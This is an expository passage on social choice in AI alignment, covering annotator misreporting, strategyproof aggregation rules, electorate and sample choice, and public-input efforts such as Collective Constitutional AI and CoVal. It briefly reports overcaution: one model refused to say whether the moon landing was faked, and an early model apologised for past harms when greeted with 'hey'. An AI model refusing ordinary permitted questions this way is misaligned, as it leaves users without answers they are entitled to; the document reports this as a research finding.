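When a training method maximises average welfare, one annotator who lies can cause almost all of that welfare to be lost. Suppose, as in a version of the proof with specific numbers, that there are 100 annotators and three features. 99 annotators give the first feature a weight of 0.01, and one gives the second feature a weight of 1. Answer X has one unit of the first feature. Answer Y has 0.01 units of the second and one unit of the third, which nobody cares about. X gives a total utility of 0.99 and Y gives 0.01,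 so training chooses X if everyone reports honestly. If the one annotator instead claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, Y appears to have a total utility of 1. Training then chooses Y, which loses about 99% of the welfare.

This works because the 99 hardly care which answer they get, so one exaggerated claim outweighs them all. Each of them loses only 0.01 because, as with distortion, the ratio can be terrible even when the stakes are small.

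Strategyproofness can also greatly reduce average welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare, however much data it has. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others, and they all share a second choice worth almost 1 to each of them. The shared answer is worth nearly 100 in total, but a dictatorship picks one annotator's favourite, which is worth about 1 in total. A rule that can only choose between two answers fixed in advance does no better, because the shared second choice could be any of thousands of answers.

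### Taking the median instead of the average

The proof of that limit assumes that every possible ranking is allowed, so Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and propose a method based on medians.

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that person's own comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, which contains the weights behind that person's reports with high probability.
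3. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians in that set.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five annotators give directness weights of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 4. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the first annotator claims −30, the average falls to −4.8 but the median stays at 1. That annotator could change the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which would move it further from their true weight of −3.

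Because the argument treats each feature separately, it holds only if the model can raise or lower any feature without changing the others. This is rarely possible in language, since a more detailed answer is usually longer. When features are tied together, an annotator can again benefit from lying. Suppose the model must choose between X and Y as before, and three annotators have weights (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0) and (0.2, 1). The medians are 0.6 and 0.4, which favour X. The first annotator slightly prefers Y, and can get it by claiming a weight of 0 instead of 0.4 on the second feature.

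Even when features are independent, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can change the sign of a median. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gain from lying ≤ constant · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, and κ is larger when that annotator's comparisons say little about some of the policies the model could adopt. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the bound.

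The bound is informative only with a lot of data. In the dataset of model answers used in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, annotators made an average of 57 comparisons each. With the 15 features in that study, √(d/n) is about 0.5. With the 768 features of the text encoder mentioned earlier, it is about 3.7, which is too large to be informative if utilities lie between 0 and 1.

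Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the average welfare lost by using this method. Apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how well the data cover the best policy, the bound is proportional to

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and the second comes from estimation error. Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second. With four times as many annotators, each would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

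The first term is too optimistic because the proof assumes that the median approaches the average as annotators are added, which holds for symmetric distributions of weights but not for skewed ones. If 60% of annotators give directness a weight of 1 and 40% give it −3, the average is −0.6 and the median is 1, however many annotators there are. The method would make the model as direct as possible, even though making it as indirect as possible would produce higher average welfare. Because the median limits the influence of extreme weights, it discounts a true report of −30 as much as a false one.

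### Menus that a report cannot enlarge

Wojtowicz and colleagues ask which rules are strategyproof when people report their weights directly, rather than having them estimated. They adapt work by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg from 1990 to show that every strategyproof rule amounts to offering each person a menu of possible model behaviours and giving them their favourite. Each person's menu depends only on what other people report.

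If a person's report can't change their menu of possible outcomes, and a truthful report gets them the best outcome on it, they can't gain by lying. Conversely, under any strategyproof rule, we can define a person's menu as every outcome they could bring about by varying their own report. Since lying never helps, a truthful report must get them the best outcome on that menu.

Under random dictatorship among 100 people, each person has a simple menu, because the other 99 reports fix 99% of the model's behaviour and that person chooses the remaining 1%. The menu is hard to write down for most other rules, and Wojtowicz and colleagues note that finding a full list of strategyproof rules is an open problem even for ordinary lotteries.

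In one large family of strategyproof rules, people vote on one decision at a time. The model faces a series of choices between two options, and each person's weights determine which option they support. The votes can be combined by any method in which an extra vote for an option never makes it less likely to be chosen and a unanimous vote always wins. Only the direction of a preference counts, so exaggerating its strength has no effect.

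In the two-group example, suppose the model must sometimes choose between A and B, sometimes between B and C, and sometimes between A and C, each time by majority vote. If the 51 falsely report that they prefer C to B, the lie that worked under Borda now hurts them. It changes only the choice between B and C, where they get C instead of B. This protection depends on each decision having only two options, so it suits a system that decides which of two patients gets a kidney better than it suits a chatbot, which chooses among countless possible answers.

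Random dictatorship belongs to this family because it chooses each option with probability equal to its share of the votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match random dictatorship's expected effect on everyone's welfare. Each person's vote can have any weight that does not depend on their report.

The rule can still lose almost all the achievable welfare in the worst case, when a small group cares strongly about something and a large majority mildly wants the opposite. The loss is provably small when everyone's weights are close to the average.

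In the same analysis, a model trained on pooled labels has, under some conditions, the same expected effect as one that draws an annotator at random for each decision and follows their choice. One condition is that the model later faces the same kinds of two-way decisions as the annotators. In this case, if annotators always choose the option they prefer, nobody can gain by lying. Annotators can still gain by lying in the Borda example because the model there gives the highest-scoring of three answers instead of settling pairs by chance.

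If choices are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, an annotator who would honestly choose an option 60% of the time can gain influence by exaggerating and choosing it every time. If everybody exaggerates as much as possible and each annotator has the same weight in every decision, the outcome is random dictatorship. The comparisons then no longer contain the information about preference intensity on which the welfare guarantees for Borda and Nash learning depend.

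### Limiting what a group can gain

Kim et al. make each answer's probability proportional to its lowest pairwise support. Annotators can still gain from some misreporting, but the method limits its effect. If a share w of annotators have the same favourite, they can't raise its probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. A third of annotators can reach at most 67%, and a fifth at most 60%.

Lying cannot raise the lowest support, u, of the group's favourite answer, because the group already supports it in every contest. Lying can reduce each other answer's lowest support, but not below the share of annotators who rank that answer first. These shares add up to 1 − w. This proves that the favourite's probability is at most u / (u + 1 − w), which is no more than (1 + w)/2.

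In the earlier example with a compromise answer, B, if the 40 annotators who rank the answers A, B, C falsely put C above B, the probabilities of A, B and C change from 30%, 44% and 26% to 40%, 25% and 35%. A's probability reaches the limit, which here equals its supporters' share of the population. But their second choice also becomes less likely and their least favourite more likely, so the lie benefits them only if they want A much more than B. Kim et al. count only the probability of a group's favourite, so their measure leaves out this loss.

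Nash learning has no such limit. In another example from the paper, three groups of almost equal size each care only about their own favourite answer and choose at random between the other two. Suppose their shares are 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3%. Nash learning then always gives the first group's favourite. If the third group instead always chooses the second group's favourite over the first's, the majorities form a cycle, and Nash learning gives the third group's own favourite 94% of the time, up from 0%.

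Kim et al. simulated such lies on the 1,297 film rankings described earlier to measure their effect with more realistic preferences. In each case, everyone with the same favourite film misreported together. The table gives the average increase in that film's probability.

| Method | Average gain from misreporting |
|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.061 |
| Nash learning | 0.012 |
| Method of Kim et al., γ = 1 | 0.0009 |

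RLHF without a KL penalty recommends one film every time, so a lie either does nothing or changes the result completely. If the average counts all 20 films equally, a gain of 0.061 means about one group in 16 could make its film win. The third method spreads its recommendations over many films, which leaves less to gain from any one lie. Its advantage over the other two disappears when γ is high enough to concentrate its recommendations on the majority's choice.

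### Paying for honesty

Economists often use payments to make honesty worthwhile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes several such schemes for feedback. Some charge participants for the effect of their reports on everyone else. Others, such as peer prediction, pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. Payments also work poorly against someone willing to give up a small fee to change a model's politics.

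Another approach gives more weight to annotators who have proved accurate. This makes sense for factual questions, but contested ones may have no correct answer to measure accuracy against.

### Who would misreport?

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Most paid annotators probably don't know the rule developers will use to combine their labels. They also judge a tiny share of the data and may never use the finished model. The Borda lie in the two-group example would require nearly half of all annotators to coordinate and to know roughly how everyone else will vote.

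Feedback from the public is more vulnerable to misreporting than feedback from contracted annotators. When developers train on ratings from ordinary users, an organised group can create many accounts, agree on what to report and watch how the model changes. Its members may also care strongly about the result. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that most research on incentives assumes professional annotators under contract, and proposes filtering and weighting the data from unvetted users.

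The evidence so far comes from theory and simulation. Kleine Buening et al. report no experiments, Kim et al. measured simulated lies, and Wojtowicz et al. calculated outcomes from preferences they assumed were sincere. None of the three papers documents a case in which annotators misreported their preferences to steer a model.

Honest annotators can also distort the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels don't record a settled preference, because people answer without having an opinion or form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing such annotators may reduce noise, but it would not stop manipulation, because someone who misreports according to a plan can easily be more consistent than someone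 answering honestly.

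## Who takes part, and whether they judge answers or principles

Every rule described so far starts from a list of annotators and a set of answers for them to judge. Developers choose both and also decide which matters the annotators have no say in. Some rules are very sensitive to who takes part. In the two-group example, replacing two of the 51 annotators with two from the other group switches the result of Nash learning without a KL penalty from A to B, while the Borda count gives B either way.

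### Choosing the electorate

Baum uses the example of a self-driving car to show how much these early choices determine the result. If the car learns how to drive from its occupants, it may well drive fast. People outside the car might prefer it to save energy and pollute less, but no method of combining the occupants' views will include theirs. The result also depends on how views are measured. An environmentalist may drive fast while believing that everyone should slow down, so a car would learn something different from observing her driving than from asking her opinion. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, in which discount rates ranged from −6%, at which later benefits count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which they count for nothing.

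Some of the people affected cannot take part. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and future generations can't answer a survey. An electorate can vote to admit new members, as when American men voted to give women the vote, but somebody has to choose the first electorate. Baum points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people who want to influence an AI that follows society's values could try to change the society itself, for instance through fertility policy.

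Conitzer and colleagues start with the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect. Developers can rarely ask all of them, but could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives. Other people would have to speak for small children and animals.

Developers could also correct an unrepresentative sample after collecting ratings. They would train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, apply it to an imagined panel that matches the population, and use a stated rule to combine the predicted ratings. This makes the electorate and the rule explicit, but the predictions may be least accurate for groups who rarely annotate.

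A sample can represent a whole population well and still be too small to describe the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani note that dividing respondents into finer groups leaves fewer people in each. If 1,000 participants are divided by five age bands, two genders and five religions, each combination contains 20 people on average. If a group is evenly split on a question, an estimate of that split from 20 people has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

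### When a sample can stand for a population

If a population favours A by 51% to 49%, a random sample of 100 people contains a majority for A only about 54% of the time. Finding the right majority 95% of the time would take about 6,800 people for this one question. But a mistake on such a close question matters little, because the model then gives the answer that 49% of people favour instead of the one that 51% favour.

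Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, therefore asks how much data a developer needs to match almost as many people's views as possible, averaged over all questions. Each data point is one randomly drawn person's answer to one randomly drawn question with two options, such as which of two answers is better. The developer has a set of candidate models, each of which gives some answer to every question, and chooses the candidate that agrees with the most data points. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average agreement with the population is within 2ε of the best candidate's, provided that

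number of data points ≥ (c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

The theorem does not specify the constant c. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of questions for which the candidates include every possible combination of answers. When V is large, some candidate can match nearly every data point by fitting the quirks of the people sampled.

The required sample size depends on how flexible the model is and how accurate the developer wants it to be, but not on the size of the population. Halving ε requires slightly more than four times as much data. For a linear reward model, V equals the number of features. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 52,000 data points for 15 features and 3.9 million for 768, each multiplied by c. A network with billions of weights would need far more, though large networks often generalise much better than such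 bounds predict.

The theorem requires both people and questions to be drawn at random. A million more comparisons from the same paid workforce would measure that workforce's judgements more precisely, but would not make the workforce more representative of the public. Developers must also decide how often to draw each question, which in Qiu's framework reflects the question's importance. Because the theorem's guarantee is about average agreement, it could be just as strong even if a minority were overruled on every question.

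A larger sample does not avoid Arrow's theorem either. Qiu proves versions of it for questions with three or more options. If the model can rank the options of every question in any order, no sample-based method can reliably respect unanimity, satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, and also settle on one order for every pair of options on which the population is not evenly split.

### A constitution from the public

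People can vote on the principles a model should follow instead of judging its answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried this with 1,002 US adults. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write that the resulting model is, to their knowledge, the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

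The participants matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. But the organisers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, because participants in unscreened pilots had submitted off-topic statements.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They started with 21 examples from the researchers, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators kept 275 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals they thought a constitution could not put into practice, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

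The researchers used the participants' votes to sort them into groups with similar opinions, and found two. They then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree with s | group g), over all groups g

This resembles Nash welfare, except that every group counts equally, whatever its size. The lowest score the researchers accepted was about 0.723, so any group in which less than 72.3% of members agreed could block a statement, even if everybody else supported it. The score also depends on how many groups the clustering finds. If 90% of every group agrees, the score is 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four.

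The researchers chose this cut-off because they knew that training worked with a constitution the size of Anthropic's own, not because a principle of fairness required it. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and kept the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They also merged similar statements by hand so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that it was unsure it had made the right choice.

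The statement that the AI should put the common good above individual rights failed for lack of consensus, and so did the opposing statement that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution therefore leaves this dispute open.

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public one placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful and slightly favoured the Anthropic model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

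When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific consensus, while the other refused to answer. This fits the public constitution's emphasis on objectivity. However, the researchers wrote some of their prompts to bring out such differences, and they had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

Some of the model's behaviour also came from decisions outside the constitution. Early versions replied to "hey" by apologising for previous harmful responses, because the training data put too much weight on harmlessness. Anthropic fixed this by reducing that weight, and the public did not vote on the new balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

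### Ranking answers and writing criteria

OpenAI asked people to judge example answers instead of its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. All could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where values matter, ranked four answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers, including three for each prompt that were meant to reflect different views of the ideal answer.

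To compare people's rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers had a language model rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends partly on how the language model interprets the document. For example, a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum can support several rankings.

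The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated method, a language model suggested new wording and kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. If closeness means agreement on pairs of answers, this method has the same aim as Kemeny's rule. In the other method, a researcher read the feedback and wrote proposals, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

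OpenAI's internal reviewers, rather than a voting rule, determined which proposals took effect. They adopted some, deferred others and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. The proposals included both clarifications of existing wording and changes to principles. The reviewers considered risks that individual rankings would not reveal, such as whether a permissive rule could allow mass manipulation. OpenAI was also less willing to change rules near the top of its instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions take priority. There are good reasons for some of this discretion, since a participant judging one political message cannot see the effect of a million of them. But the participants never voted on the final proposals, so it is unclear whether the wording reflected what they meant.

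The CoVal dataset, which Holliday and colleagues used to test DPO and Nash learning, came from the same study. Participants also rated six criteria for a good answer to each prompt, from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). After cleaning, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

The full version of CoVal keeps conflicting criteria and gives each one a weight:

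weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest achievable total. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Only the author of a new criterion rated it, so one person can have a lot of influence. An author who exaggerates by rating a criterion 10 can give it the same weight as one that 16 people rate 5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

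For each prompt, the shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that do not conflict. A language model helped to merge and select them, and people reviewed the result. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant's criterion called for relevant Islamic context, while another criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the participants' dominant views.

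The researchers tested the scores by asking 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in slightly more than 60% of comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's overall ranking on about three quarters of pairs. The researchers built that ranking from each answer's average position, which is the Borda count, so the higher figure shows agreement with a compromise that differs from many individuals' rankings.

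In February 2025, OpenAI said it wanted to consider much broader public input. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms OpenAI is investing in to help people keep control over how AI behaves. In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues presented CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis. They warned that its scores measure agreement with one group of participants, and that training a model to maximise those scores could encourage superficial checklist answers or amplify harmful criteria. OpenAI has thus presented public input as advice that its own staff weigh against other concerns.

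### What people agree on when they judge principles

Principles tend to attract more agreement than answers. In the Anthropic study, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed with the median statement was about 75 percentage points. But people who agree that a model should be unbiased may still disagree about which answer is unbiased. Asking them to judge specific answers reveals such disagreements, but not why they chose as they did or what they would want in a new case. CoVal collects both rankings and criteria, so it shows where people disagree and what their reasons are, but only for the prompts in the dataset.

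Another approach is to ask about the values behind people's principles. *OpenAI x DFT* reports an OpenAI-funded trial with 500 Americans. A chatbot asked each participant how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult request, such as a question about abortion, and tried to identify the value behind their view. Participants then read stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. The organisers recorded one value as wiser than another if most participants judged it wiser and few thought the reverse. Of the 71 possible links between values that had enough votes, they rejected only two because participants disagreed about which value was wiser.

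This is a form of pairwise majority voting that also requires low disagreement. It found agreement across party lines, but a language model wrote the stories, and a story in which someone replaces one value with another may itself encourage readers to see the change as progress. The participants also had not used a model trained on the results.

### The objection to preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should be aligned with norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with preferences. They propose that the people affected should negotiate those norms.

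Preferences can be an unreliable input for several reasons. People may be uninformed or, as Ghafouri and colleagues found with many annotators, may have no settled view to report. Preferences can also be adaptive: people who have long gone without something stop asking for it. And some preferences are unjust. One CoVal prompt comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants gave a negative rating to helping the manager within the law. On the role-based view, helping would have been wrong even if they had rated it positively, just as a good employment adviser would refuse to help regardless of public opinion.

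One response is to use the preferences people would have after careful reflection. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves preferences, and cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children. Developers would also have to decide how people should reflect, for example alone or in groups.

The objection is strong against treating every comparison as a vote on what is right, but much weaker against social choice as a whole, because people who negotiate norms will also disagree and need a way to decide. Conitzer and colleagues point out that social choice theory covers approvals, grades and judgements about whether propositions are true, as well as preferences.

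### Three judges

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant has to pay damages. The law requires payment only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Must pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for payment and a different majority rejects payment. The defendant therefore pays if the court votes on the conditions and derives the verdict from the results, but not if it votes on the verdict directly.

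Developers face the same choice between asking people about principles and asking them about answers, and it can decide the outcome even with the same people and simple majority rule. Suppose three annotators agree that a model should answer a medical question if and only if the information is reliable and the user is unlikely to misuse it. One thinks both conditions are met, one thinks only the first is, and one thinks only the second is. If they vote on each condition, both pass and the model answers. If they vote on the answer itself, two of the three oppose answering and the model refuses.

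Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this difficulty is general. If people may hold any consistent views on linked propositions like these, no rule can treat everyone equally, decide every proposition in the same way from people's judgements of it, and always give a complete and consistent result. The Condorcet cycle in the three-group example is a similar case if we treat each majority preference as an accepted proposition.

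A higher threshold can prevent the inconsistency. In the Anthropic study, every accepted statement had the support of at least 72.3% of participants, so at most 27.7% failed to support it. For any three accepted statements, the people who failed to support at least one make up at most about 83% of participants, so at least about 17% supported all three. If those people's views are consistent, the three statements must be too. The three judges' verdict would not pass this threshold, since each part of it has only two thirds of the votes. The argument doesn't work for four or more statements. It also assumes that everyone voted on every statement, but participants saw only a fraction of them.

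A rule with a high threshold, accepting only what nearly everyone supports, leaves out the questions that divide people most, but the model must still respond when a user asks about them.

### Agreed principles that conflict

Logically consistent principles can still favour different answers to the same prompt. The public constitution includes one principle favouring balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation, and another favouring the response that least expands on conspiracy theories. These principles conflict when a user asks whether the moon landing was faked. The public model defended the scientific consensus, as most people would probably want, but participants had not voted on which principle should take priority. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

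Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare this freedom to a judge's discretion when legal principles conflict or do not settle a case. A person or model applying the principles can use that freedom arbitrarily, and a trained model may not resolve conflicts as its annotators did. If nobody checks how the model applies the principles, a vote on them therefore gives the public less control than it appears to.

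Conitzer and colleagues suggest having people also judge the trade-offs between principles. Participants would rank specific answers and explain their rankings by how well each answer satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system would then learn to rate answers on each principle separately, and learn from the rankings how to weight and combine those ratings. People could inspect the learned weights, unlike the judgement of a model that applies a constitution. But people also disagree about how much each principle should count, so developers would still need a rule for combining different people's weights.
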